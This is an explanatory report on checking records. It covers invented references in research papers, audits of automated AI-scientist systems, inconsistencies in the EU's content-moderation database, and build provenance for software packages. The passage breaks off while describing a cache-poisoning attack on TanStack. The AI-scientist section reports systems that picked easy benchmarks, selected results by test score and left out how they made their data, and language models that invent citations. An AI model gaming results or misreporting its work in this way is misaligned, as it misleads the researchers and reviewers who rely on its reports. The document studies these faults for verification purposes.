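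GPTZero has an interest in finding invented references, and nobody outside the company confirmed the ones it flagged. Shmatko and colleagues state that the software catches 99 of every 100 flawed references. They also state that its false-alarm rate is higher than its miss rate, but they don't say what the false-alarm rate is. The manual check should have removed most false alarms, and anyone can check the published list.

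The conference's board replied that wrong references don't necessarily invalidate a paper. In a statement quoted in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026), the board suggests that an author may have given a language model a partial description of a real work and asked for a formatted reference. This seems to have happened at least once. After GPTZero published its list, one paper's authors supplied the real article they had meant to cite, which has a different title and mostly different authors. The explanation is harder to accept for the paper with 13 invented references. In either case, readers can't find the evidence by looking up the printed reference.

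One false reference in a NeurIPS paper had already appeared in an earlier preprint (a paper posted online before peer review), so Ansari suggests that it came from a model's training data. Both papers describe a method called NFL-BA, so the preprint is probably an early draft of the NeurIPS paper, with the reference list carried over.

### The largest studies

Two 2026 studies each covered about 2.5 million papers, but they measured different things.

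| Study | What it checked | What it found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 NeurIPS papers | 100 invented references in 53 papers | No rate given; staff checked the flags |
| Topaz and colleagues | 97.1 million references in biomedical papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers | About 9% of the references it classed as invented |
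| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references in four archives, 2020 to 2025 | An estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 | No rate for single references; subtracts the error rate from before language models |

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter in the medical journal *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used software to compare references that carried a PubMed number with the PubMed entry for that number. A language model then removed mismatches caused only by formatting, such as shortened titles. The software searched four databases for the remaining mismatches and classed a reference as invented only if it appeared in none of them. Three reviewers, who didn't always agree, examined a sample of 500 entries without seeing the software's verdicts. Their results imply that about 360 of the 4,046 references classed as invented may be real. The test didn't measure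 how many invented references the software missed.

The share of papers with an invented reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated a total without deciding which individual references were false. Their method has four steps:

1. Search for each title in an index built from two large databases, which matched 95.1% of references.
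2. Use a language model to remove entries that aren't academic references and to repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched.
3. Search for the remaining titles on Google Scholar.
4. Subtract the unmatched rate from before language models came into wide use, which reflects ordinary errors and gaps in the databases.

By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers, and 0.39% on arXiv, a large preprint archive. It was 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly holds working papers in law and the social sciences. The subtraction assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old rate. The estimate would be too high if authors had started citing more unindexed material for reasons unrelated to AI. But the excess was larger in fields where the writing showed more signs of AI use, which supports AI use as the explanation.

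Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, about twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in the archive's open-access papers over three years. The difference is probably mainly because Topaz and colleagues excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed number. An invented paper has no PubMed entry, so many invented references would have no number either. The lower figure is better read as a count of fairly certain cases than as an estimate of the total.

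Neither study proves that a language model wrote any particular false reference. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares the two, notes that the *Lancet* letter also lists deliberate manipulation and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) as possible causes.

Later checks remove few invented references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Some invented references now also have entries on Google Scholar, which lists works that other papers cite even when it can't find the works themselves. This makes looking up a reference a weaker test of whether it is real. In the third step of their check, Zhao and colleagues accepted a title if several papers cited it consistently, so an invented reference that enough authors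 had copied would count as real.

### Why correct formatting gives no warning

A reference style, like a schema, fixes the order of the authors, title, journal, year and page numbers. A language model that has processed millions of references can produce one in the right format even when no real work matches it. A commentary in the journal *PNAS* is an example. According to *谁的锅？*, a Chinese news article by Li and Mei (2026), the commentary's authors asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references. Most of the dozen or so references it returned don't appear in any public database. The journal retracted the commentary in July 2026. Searching PubMed for each number would have returned the correct details.

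The content of invented references also looks right. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a surgical paper in which 60% of 30 checked references were invented. Each had a title on the paper's narrow topic, the names of real urologists and a recent date. Zhao and colleagues found that real researchers named in invented references had published 68.8% more papers than those named in comparable real references. A reviewer is therefore quite likely to recognise the names.

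A working link is weak evidence that a reference is real. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for literature reviews on mental health. The model invented 35 of 176 references and gave a DOI for 33 of the 35. Of those DOIs, 21 worked but led to unrelated articles. To catch these, a reviewer would have to compare the linked article with the reference, and a hurried one may stop once the page loads.

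Checking a few references is also unreliable, because most affected papers have only one or two false ones. If one of a paper's 50 references is invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

Reviewers also miss poor imitations of real references. One NeurIPS paper credited two works to "Firstname Lastname and Others" and still passed review. The conference had told reviewers to flag invented references, but some evidently didn't read the reference list. Automatic lookup before review would catch such cases with little effort, along with most wholly invented references.

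### Real sources that don't support the claim

Zhao and colleagues consider it more common, and harder to detect, for authors to cite a real work for something it doesn't show. People did this long before language models. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) cites an estimate, from a manual check, that about a quarter of citations misreport their source in some way and about 12% do so seriously.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes another cause of this mistake in AI research agents, which search the literature and write reports. These agents usually find sources by similarity of topic, so a search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" returns papers that mention both X and Y, including papers that found no effect. The paper cites tests in which between 40% and 80% of agents' citations were accurate, depending on the system. It also describes ChemCrow,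 a chemistry agent that planned correct reactions but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. Checking only that those papers existed would not have caught the error.

To test whether a source supports a claim, a checker has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim, including any conditions on the finding. For example, a trial of evening walks in 40 hospital patients may not justify a statement about everyone who relapses. Software can find the passage and suggest a verdict, but *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* describes current tools as unreliable at this task and reserves the test for spot checks.

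### Checking results against logs and code

A checker can look up a cited paper by its DOI, but no registry holds the true values for a results table. If an AI system reports 72% accuracy, the checker needs evidence of how the system got that figure.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two openly available AI scientists, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a puzzle whose answers the systems couldn't have memorised, in which a program must learn whether a row of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule. They then looked for four faults:

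- **Poor benchmark selection:** choosing easy datasets that make a method look good.
- **Data leakage:** letting the test data influence training, like giving a student the exam questions in advance.
- **Metric misuse:** reporting only the measure of success that gives the best figure.
- **Post-hoc selection:** running several versions and reporting the one with the best test score.

When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each dataset, it chose 47.1% of its datasets from the easiest group, compared with 18.0% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were. Neither system showed signs of deliberately choosing a measure that made its results look better, though Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure came first in its instructions.

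Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test answers to detect leakage. With 20% reversed, even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should score about 80%, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in two of its ten runs at that level. It hadn't looked at the test answers, but in several runs it had made its own data or used only part of the data supplied, and some of the resulting papers didn't mention this.

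The test for post-hoc selection gave each system five candidate experiments to choose from. At first, the candidate with the best development results also had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose it in 82% of trials and never chose the worst candidate. Luo and colleagues then reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. The system now chose the candidate with the best development results in 31.5% of trials and the one with the worst in 49%. Agent Laboratory shifted in the same direction, but less. Test scores should play no part in this choice, because a score used to select a method no longer fairly measures how well that method works on new data.

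Luo and colleagues then measured how well a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 research projects, half of which had it, so guessing would be right half the time. They gave the model either the paper alone or the paper with the system's logs and code.

| Fault | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, paper with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
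| Poor benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The checker caught 78.3% of faults, up from 47.0%, and wrongly flagged 30.0% of sound projects, down from 44.3%. A more capable model might do better in both conditions, but it couldn't recover facts that the paper leaves out.

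The experiment doesn't show whether the logs or the code helped more, because the checker got both together. The researchers also planted some of the faults by hand and altered the logs to match, so the logs contained evidence of those faults. The checker's 30% false-alarm rate is too high for rejecting papers automatically. If 10 out of 100 papers had a fault, it would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag 27 others.

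### A best-of-twenty run reported as the only run

Suppose an AI scientist writes twenty versions of a program that answers yes-or-no questions. None has learned anything, so each guesses at random on a test of 1,000 questions. A typical version gets about 500 right, but the best of twenty will usually get around 530 by luck. The paper reports only that version, as a method with an accuracy of 53%.

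A single guesser reaches 53% only about 3% of the time, so a reader who thinks there was one run will reasonably conclude that the method probably works. But the chance that at least one of twenty guessers reaches 53% is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. The description of how the system got the figure is therefore misleading, even though the figure is correct.

Rerunning the winning version with the same settings and the same random numbers gives 53% again, which would falsely reassure a reviewer. A full log would expose the problem because it would list the other nineteen runs and their scores. The code might also reveal it, if it contains a loop that tries twenty versions and keeps the highest score. The winner would score about 50% on a fresh set of questions, but that wouldn't show how it got 53% the first time.

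Suppose the system saves its files only when a run beats the previous best, and overwrites the old ones. The log then describes one complete run with valid times and a correct score. If the system also deletes the loop from the final code, a checker who has the paper, log and code will see no sign of the other nineteen runs. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss misuse that never reaches the logs. Evidence of the missing runs has to come from outside the research system, such as tool receipts from the runtime or the computing centre's record of how many jobs ran, which would show twenty runs where the paper describes one.

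Even if nobody intends it, a system built to keep its best attempt will routinely produce such papers unless its designers make it report how many attempts it made.

### Auditing claim by claim

A complete log may record that an agent opened sixty papers and ran forty programs, but not which of them are supposed to justify a particular sentence in the conclusion, so a checker may still have a lot of work to do. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from steps that merely influenced it. If an agent reads a false note and acts on it, the note influenced the action but isn't evidence for any conclusion.

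In February 2026, Rasheed and colleagues proposed to audit research agents at the level of single claims. Each important claim would have a link to the specific passage or result behind it, with a label for how the two are related. W3C's PROV can record that an activity used a source, but it doesn't by itself express that the source contradicts a claim. They suggest judging an agent's report by four measures:

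- **Provenance coverage:** how many of the claims have links to evidence.
- **Provenance soundness:** how many of those links lead to evidence that really supports the claim.
- **Contradiction transparency:** whether the report shows conflicting evidence.
- **Audit effort:** how much work a person needs to check it.

An experiment by an earlier version of The AI Scientist shows the kind of error such links could catch. The task was to train neural networks with less computing power without losing accuracy. The new method was more accurate but used more computing power, and the paper still claimed improved training efficiency, mainly on the evidence of accuracy. A link from the efficiency claim to the measurements of computing power would have carried the label "contradicts".

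Some systems add a second agent to review the draft. Rasheed and colleagues point out that the reviewer often works from the same collected evidence as the writer. It can detect disagreements between the text and the tables, but it is likely to accept a wrong measure that the writer chose at the start.

Qian and Ge proposed a more formal version, the verification graph, in November 2026. It breaks a report into small claims and links each one to pieces of evidence, such as a quoted passage or a line of a log. A link can mark the evidence as supporting the claim, contradicting it, giving context or replacing older evidence. Other links show which claims depend on one another. The graph also stores the settings and tool calls behind the work, and estimates of the resources needed to make the report checkable, run the checks, and find out whether the checks are reliable.

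Auditors can't check everything, so Qian and Ge treat an audit as an optimisation problem in which the auditor picks the checks most likely to lead to the right verdict while staying within a separate limit for each resource. In the best-of-twenty example, the claim that the method beats guessing depends on two other claims, that it scored 53% and that there was only one run. A line in the log supports the score, but there is no evidence for the number of runs, and an auditor could see that gap before spending any computing time on a rerun.

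This works only if the graph includes the claim about the number of runs. The paper may never state that claim, so the program that extracts claims could easily miss it. The program can also drop context. If a source reports that a drug helped mice and the program extracts only that the drug helped, a checker may approve a link that the original sentence wouldn't justify. Links can also be wrong from the start, and the agent that wrote the report may have written them too. Training such an agent to score well on provenance coverage could teach it to attach a plausible passage to every sentence.

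Qian and Ge accept most of this and describe the graph as "deliberately not a guarantee of truth". They would accept a graph only if it meets a minimum score for faithfulness, which is how well it preserves the report's real claims and support. But measuring faithfulness means comparing the graph with the report and its sources, which is much of the work the graph was meant to save. Requiring a minimum score makes sense only if carefully checking some graphs reliably indicates how faithful the rest are. They report no tests of the method yet, but suggest trying it on reports with planted flaws, natural flaws and no flaws, and warn that planted flaws may be easier to spot than ordinary omissions.

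If software recorded the evidence links while the agent worked, the agent would have fewer chances to choose flattering ones than if it supplied them afterwards. The software can show that the agent opened the trial by Okafor and Lind before it wrote the sentence about evening walks, but someone still has to read the trial correctly to determine whether it supports the sentence.

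## The European Union's database of content moderation decisions

It is harder for outsiders to check a social media company's figures on the posts it removes than for a reviewer to check a research paper. The reviewer can look up the paper's references or ask for its code, but the company holds the posts and the logs. Outsiders can, however, consult a very large set of records that European law requires these companies to publish about their own moderation decisions.

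The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the European Union adopted in 2022, requires companies that host other people's content to send users a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict something those users have posted. The statement sets out the restriction, the rule behind it and the facts the company relied on. Online platforms, such as social networks, marketplaces and app stores, must also send a copy without personal data to the DSA Transparency Database, which opened to the public in September 2023. In early September 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous six months. The platforms had marked 43% of those decisions as fully automated.

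### What a platform submits

Nobody could type billions of statements by hand, so the large platforms have software that sends them to the database, up to 100 at a time. Platforms with few decisions to report can use a web form. The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists the fields, of which these are the main ones:

| Status | Fields |
|---|---|
| Always required | The facts behind the decision; whether the content broke the law or the platform's terms; the category of violation; the type of content; the countries affected; the dates of the content and the decision; what prompted the decision; whether software found the content; whether software took the decision |
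| Required in some cases | At least one restriction on visibility, payments, service or account; the legal or contractual ground, with an explanation; a description wherever the platform chose "other" as the type of content |
| Optional | The language of the content; further categories; keywords; a link to the rule |

The database rejects a statement if the field for automated decisions contains "maybe", or if a restriction ends before it starts, and one faulty statement causes the whole batch to be rejected. But none of the listed rules compares the date of the decision with the date of the content, so a platform can report that it removed a post before it was published. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) found 12,010 such statements from TikTok in 2024 data, and others from Facebook, Snapchat and LinkedIn. Comparing the two dates would have caught them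 all. They were a tiny share of the total, about 0.1% of TikTok's submissions on the worst day.

Most errors are harder to find because the database doesn't contain the content itself. The European Commission's *General FAQ* mentions regular consistency checks, but someone who reads that a platform removed a video as a scam can't watch the video to check the claim. An outsider can compare the statements with the transparency reports that the DSA also requires. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must publish these reports twice a year, with totals for their moderation decisions and their use of automation.

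### X's statements and X's report

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, made the first systematic comparison between the statements platforms file in the database and the platforms' own reports. It covered all 353.12 million statements that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, and used each platform's latest report. X, formerly Twitter, had the largest discrepancies.

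| | X's transparency report | X's statements in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 28 August to 20 October 2023 | 25 September 2023 to 2 January 2024 |
| Decisions | 2.05 million | 466,400 |
| Automated | 36.5% of actions on content, 74.3% of actions on accounts | None |
| Main subject | Spam accounts; among posts, violent speech | Synthetic media, such as AI-generated images (99.8%) |

Timing could be an innocent explanation, since the two periods share only 26 days. If X did file a statement for every action, at most 466,400 of the reported actions fell within those 26 days and at least 1.58 million in the 28 days before. Even if X took no action in the ten weeks after 20 October, its rate of moderation would have had to drop by about two thirds when the database opened. A purge of spam accounts in early September could explain part of the difference, but hardly all of it.

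The schema might explain more of the discrepancy, because its permitted content types (app, audio, image, product, synthetic media, text, video and other) did not include accounts. About 2 million of the actions in X's report were against accounts, so X may have left most of them out of the database because they didn't fit. That would explain the low total, but not the number of decisions about content. The report gives about 56,000 actions on content, or roughly 1,000 a day. In the database, 71% of X's statements restrict the visibility of content, which comes to about 3,300 a day. The database therefore has too many decisions about content to match the report, unless the report left out some milder restrictions.

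The missing entry also doesn't explain the synthetic media. X could have chosen "other" and written "account" in the description, as Facebook and Instagram did when they had the same problem with accounts.

The word "automated" is also open to interpretation. X's report describes software that finds rule-breaking content and, in some cases, acts on it without a human reviewer. A platform could reasonably call some of those decisions partially automated, which is an option in the schema. X instead marked every decision as not automated and also answered "no" to the separate question of whether software had found the content.

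None of these explanations covers everything. Even so, the comparison proves only that at least one of the two sources is wrong or defines its terms differently. It doesn't show which, and both could be wrong. The best reason to distrust the database entries is that X dated every decision in them to the day the content appeared. Taken together, its statements describe a staff who found and judged every item by hand on the day it was posted, which Trujillo and colleagues consider very implausible. X's report was also among the most detailed of the eight, which is another good reason to suspect the database entries, but a detailed report can still be wrong.

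### Cases with a better excuse

TikTok's discrepancy ran in the opposite direction. The automated share of removals, excluding advertisements, was 45% in its report and 95% in the database. The report covered only September 2023, so it overlapped with the database for six days. TikTok could have doubled its use of automation within weeks, though that would be surprising. The two sources may also count differently. If a user reports a video and software then removes it, one team might count the removal as automated and another might not. There is no good way to tell which official figure better reflects how much of TikTok's moderation was automated.

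The mismatch at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, probably comes mostly from different readings of what counts as "fully automated". Meta's reports gave automated shares of 94% for Facebook and 98% for Instagram, yet neither platform marked any decision in the database as fully automated. Nearly all their statements were marked "partially automated", so the sources agree if the two categories are counted together. The Commission's guidance defines a fully automated decision as one in which the whole "decision-process" ran without human intervention, but it doesn't define that process. Meta has people check how accurate its software is, and it may count those checks as human intervention. Trujillo and colleagues disagree with that reading because nobody looks at the individual post before the software acts. They suggest the clearer rule that a decision is fully automated if no person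 handled that particular item.

YouTube filed 732,400 statements for decisions taken on 5 October 2023, compared with a typical 112,800 a day. Almost all of them concerned advertisements, which YouTube said it had disabled without automation. Reviewing them at one a minute would take about 1,500 people working eight-hour shifts. But if one employee bans an advertiser with thousands of advertisements, a platform might truthfully record thousands of manual decisions. The statements don't contain enough detail to check whether that happened here.

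Evidence from outside Snapchat showed that several hundred of its statements contained a false entry. They gave the source of the complaint as a "trusted flagger", which under the DSA is an organisation that a national authority has appointed to report illegal content, but the authorities hadn't yet appointed any. Snapchat had an older programme of its own with the same name, and Trujillo and colleagues treat the entries as an honest mistake. The schema check could not catch it, because "trusted flagger" was a permitted value from the first day.

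### When two reports agree

If X's two sources had both put the automated share at 74.3%, the strength of that agreement as confirmation would have depended on where the figures came from.

Suppose a platform keeps one internal log of its decisions, and there is a 10% chance that a fault in the log distorts the share of decisions recorded as automated. One team uses the log to fill the database and another uses it to write the transparency report, and each has a 5% chance of introducing an error of its own. A figure is right only if the log is right and the team copied it correctly. The probability of both is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, so before comparing the two figures, an auditor should put the chance that a given one is wrong at 14.5%.

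The auditor then finds that the two figures match. Separate copying errors would rarely produce the same number, so both teams almost certainly copied the log correctly. But correct copies match whether the log is right or wrong, so the match is no evidence of whether the log is right. The chance of error falls from 14.5% to about 10% and stays there, even if third and fourth reports from the same log also agree.

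Two sources that observed the decisions separately would be far more useful. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and two wrong figures coincide one time in ten, then both sources are right 81% of the time and give the same wrong figure 0.1% of the time. When their figures match, the chance that they are wrong is 0.1 ÷ 81.1, or about 0.12%.

Comparing a company's reports with each other is therefore much better at exposing errors than at confirming accuracy. A company could also easily avoid bad publicity by generating both reports from the same file, which would eliminate the mismatches without correcting any errors in the file.

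### Whether the records have improved

The April 2026 election study by Tessa and colleagues, one of the largest studies of the database so far, covers 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024, the months around the European Parliament election. The platforms' risk assessments described special measures for the election, such as dedicated teams and closer monitoring, but in the database the number of decisions and the delays before them barely changed.

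The platforms may still have acted, because a preventive measure, such as adding links to official voting information, restricts nobody and so produces no statement. The records were also too vague to reveal much. On average, the platforms put 41% of their statements into a catch-all category called "scope of platform service", almost the same as in the first 100 days. TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn left every optional field empty. When YouTube or TikTok filed an unusually large number of statements on one day, the researchers mostly couldn't tell whether this was related to the election.

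The exception was a peak at LinkedIn on 11 September 2024, when the platform acted against comments posted in mid-July. LinkedIn had chosen the specific category for harm to civic discourse or elections and cited misinformation in its statements, so the link to the election was easy to see. X still marked 99% of its decisions as manual and reported no delay between a post and its removal.

In a bigger change, the Commission introduced a common template for companies' transparency reports and changed the database's categories to match, starting with data from July 2025. Each company had previously chosen its own report format, which made comparisons slow and sometimes impossible. The first reports in the new format were due in late February 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) presents consistency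 checks "at scale" as one of the benefits.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci carried out such checks in May in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026), using all 630.27 million statements that the same eight platforms filed in the second half of 2025. The table shows the decisions that platforms took on their own initiative because content broke their terms. The two columns should be the same.

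| Platform | Statements in the database | Decisions in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 million | 48.25 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
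| YouTube, other content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

The periods now coincide, so mismatched dates, the explanation that was hardest to test in 2023, can no longer account for the discrepancies. Late filing could still shift some decisions from one half-year to the next. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days and had a median delay of 17.6 days, while X filed nothing on 52 days and had a median delay of 30.9 days. But a month's delay can't explain the difference between 20.87 million decisions and none. X files all its statements as responses to notices of illegal content, but its report describes millions of decisions of a different kind. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams at X produce the two sets of records.

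Snapchat filed only 2.45 million statements of all kinds in the database, so at least 17 million of the decisions in its transparency report have no statement, unless the report counts decisions in some other way. For decisions that followed a formal notice of illegal content, the report gives 2,961 and the database 1,755,538. Perhaps the software that fills the database treats every user complaint as a formal notice, but putting decisions in the wrong category would not explain the shortfall in total statements. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the original version about five weeks after publication, so anyone who repeats the comparison needs to note which version they used.

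The closest match in the table is for advertisements on YouTube, where the two totals differ by less than 2%. But the two sources differ widely on how many of those decisions involved automation. Agreement on one field is therefore little reason to trust another, even when the records evidently describe the same decisions.

Trujillo and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't detect a decision that a platform left out of both sources. If TikTok had omitted the same million removals from its statements and its report, the gap between the two columns would be the same.

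Some of their other checks are more conclusive. X reported more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total, which is impossible. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands. According to official statistics, compiled by an office with no stake in the matter, the country had 18 million residents, 8.5 million businesses and about 2 million foreign tourists a month. YouTube's figure is 1.65 times the total of these groups, which cover everyone and everything that could plausibly count as a user, so it can't be a count of separate users. Google, which owns YouTube, says its count may include some people more than once because they use several devices, though the figures are for signed-in users.

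YouTube's report also puts the share of rule-breaking content that its software detects at 99.96% for advertisements and 0.15% for everything else. Taken literally, the second figure means that the software finds only about one in 670 of the videos and comments it should. That figure may be an error or may follow an unusual definition.

The new schema still has no content type for accounts, so Facebook and Instagram file more than three quarters of their statements under "other".

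### Checking against the platforms' own data

*From Reports to Reality* (2025), a study of Instagram, compares four kinds of document: three from the company (its transparency reports, its statements of reasons, and its assessment of the risks it creates) and one from outside it (the reports of independent auditors).

Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, want to check the statements against the content itself. Article 40 of the DSA gives regulators and approved researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms. The proposed check has four steps:

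1. Obtain all the content that a platform moderated in a given period, along with the data stored about each item, such as its date and any internal labels.
2. Use AI to classify each item by the type of violation.
3. Combine the results into the statement that the platform should have filed.
4. Compare this with the statement in the database and pass any differences to the authorities.

Comparing the statements with the posts would be a strong test of some fields. If a platform labels nearly everything as synthetic media, a researcher who can see the posts will soon notice that many are ordinary text. The comparison might also reveal removed posts for which the platform never filed a statement.

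Reconstructing the statements would be a weaker check on whether decisions were automated. A post doesn't show whether a person or a program removed it, so the researcher would have to rely on the platform's stored label. If that label is wrong, the reconstructed statement will match the original because both contain the same error. The platform also selects the data it hands over, and could leave out the same decisions it left out of the database. The AI classifier would add errors of its own. With 630 million statements in half a year, a classifier that was wrong 1% of the time would produce 6.3 million false alarms.

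Tessa and colleagues don't report a trial of the method. Getting the data may be the hardest part. They describe hard-to-find request forms, narrow rules on who may apply, and slow, vague replies from platforms. A regulator is better placed than a university to insist on getting the data.

Users are another possible source of evidence. Each person whose post a platform restricts should receive a statement of reasons, and the platform can't edit a copy that the user has saved. If many users shared their copies, researchers could look for decisions that are missing from the database or explained differently there. Matching the copies to database entries would be awkward because the database leaves out personal data. A saved copy is also still the platform's own description of what it did, but the comparison would at least show whether the platform gave the user and the public the same reasons.

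### What 25 statements explain

Even a truthful statement may be of little use if it doesn't explain the decision. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, tested this in November with one real statement from each of 25 platforms, including Reddit, Airbnb, Pinterest and several national marketplaces. He put the platforms in random order and took the first statement listed for each, nearly always from 2 November. A language model then graded how well each statement answered ten questions that a reader would need answered to understand, rely on, repeat or challenge the decision, and Brandes checked the grades.

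All 25 statements included full information on who had made the decision and what the restriction was. Only 7 included full information on what the platform had objected to, what material it had considered, or how the rule applied. The free text in the other 18 did not explain why the item broke the rule, even though the schema has a field for that explanation. Most of these 18 repeated the rule or the category, or described the platform's procedure.

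The count of 7 depends on a generous standard. It includes a statement that a platform rejected a photograph for a "Photo Quality Issue", without an explanation of what was wrong with it. Only one statement meets the stricter standard of giving a fact about the particular item. It named two permissions that a browser extension requested but didn't use, so the developer would know what to fix.

None of the 25 statements explained how to challenge the decision, but the platforms aren't at fault because the database has no field for this information. The European Commission left it out on the grounds that only the affected user needs it.

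This sample is too small to represent billions of statements. It gives a marketplace with a handful of decisions as much weight as Pinterest, which has millions. Nobody has independently repeated the grading. Brandes also adopted the stricter standard only after the reading had begun, though he reports both sets of results. The outcome did go against his prediction that most statements would explain how the rule applied.

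Two of the statements show what can happen when a platform has to fill in a field and has nothing to put there. One had "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts behind the decision. In the other, the platform explained that its moderators didn't know the date of the content, so it had copied the date of the decision to be able to upload the statement. Software that always did this would produce a record like X's, in which every decision falls on the day of the post, though there is no evidence that X's software works this way.

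Trujillo and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the Commission make the keyword field compulsory, so that platforms would have to be more specific about each violation. But as Brandes points out, a platform can fill in a required field without giving a real answer. The keyword list includes "other", which platforms already use heavily. In the database's first 100 days, YouTube added a keyword to about 83% of its statements, and the keyword was "other" every time.

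## Software packages with valid build certificates and malicious code

Outsiders can't check most of the moderation statements in the EU's database because the platforms hold the posts. They can check much more about open-source software, because anyone can download a program's source code, the finished package and, in many cases, a signed certificate that links the two. In May and June 2026, attackers still published malicious packages with genuine certificates whose details were correct.

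### From source code to package

Programmers write a program as text, called source code, and usually keep every version of it in a repository on a site such as GitHub. Most users instead install a package, a ready-to-use file made from the source code. Many projects use a build service to make the package. The service starts a temporary machine, follows the project's build instructions and uploads the package to a registry, where users download it. GitHub's build service is GitHub Actions, and its instruction files are called workflows. The main registry for JavaScript, the programming language of most websites, is npm.

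A user who installs a package from npm can read the source code on GitHub, but she can't easily tell whether that code produced the package. Someone might have built it from different code or replaced the file afterwards. Build provenance addresses this with an attestation that contains a hash of the package and records the repository, branch, workflow and build service used to make it. A branch is a separate line of work within a repository, and most projects release from one named "main".

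The user's software checks that the downloaded file's hash matches the one in the attestation and that the signature is valid. If both checks succeed, nobody has replaced the package since it was signed. Provenance also makes impostor packages easier to spot, because an attacker who uploads a package under a misleading name can't get an attestation for the real project's repository without breaking into the project or its build.

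### What a Sigstore signature proves

A signing key that a project keeps for years is a target for thieves. Sigstore, a free public signing service, avoids this by using a new key for each signature. For a package built on GitHub, the process has five steps:

1. GitHub gives the running build an identity token, a short-lived credential that states which repository, workflow and branch the build belongs to.
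2. The build creates a pair of keys and sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks that the token came from GitHub and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity for a few minutes.
4. The build signs the attestation with the private key and then discards the key.
5. Sigstore records the signature and the certificate in Rekor, a public log that anyone can search.

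npm can accept the same kind of token instead of a password when a build uploads a package, an arrangement known as trusted publishing.

A valid signature proves that somebody with an identity token from a particular workflow and branch signed this exact statement, and the log entry proves that the signature existed by a certain time. Neither proves that the project's own instructions made the package, because other code running in the build may be able to obtain the token.

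### The SLSA levels

How easily such code can reach the token depends on the build service. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an open framework for judging how well a build resists tampering. SLSA's *Build*, the part of the specification that deals with build services, defines three levels above zero:

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
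| Build Level 1 | A provenance record, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the code |
| Build Level 2 | A hosted build service that generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| Build Level 3 | A service that also stops builds from influencing one another and keeps signing secrets away from the project's build steps | Tampering during the build |

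At Level 2, forging provenance takes a deliberate attack, "though this may be easy to perform", according to the specification. The level therefore mainly deters unsophisticated attackers and people with a lot to lose, such as employees who could be fired. At Level 3, a forger would need to exploit a weakness that is beyond the ability of most attackers.

The levels also differ in whom the user has to trust. At Level 2, a developer who can influence a project's build can also influence its provenance, so the user has to trust every such developer. At Level 3, the user has to trust the company that runs the build service.

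### Six minutes on 11 May

TanStack publishes free JavaScript libraries for building websites, one of which had about 12 million downloads a week (Hartman, 2026, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*). According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, an attacker proposed a change to the project's code, and one of the project's workflows automatically ran the proposed code before anyone had reviewed it. The code planted files in a cache, a store of components that later builds reuse to save time. Two minutes after the build service saved the cache, the attacker reset the proposal so that it showed no changed files, then closed it, but the planted files stayed in the cache.

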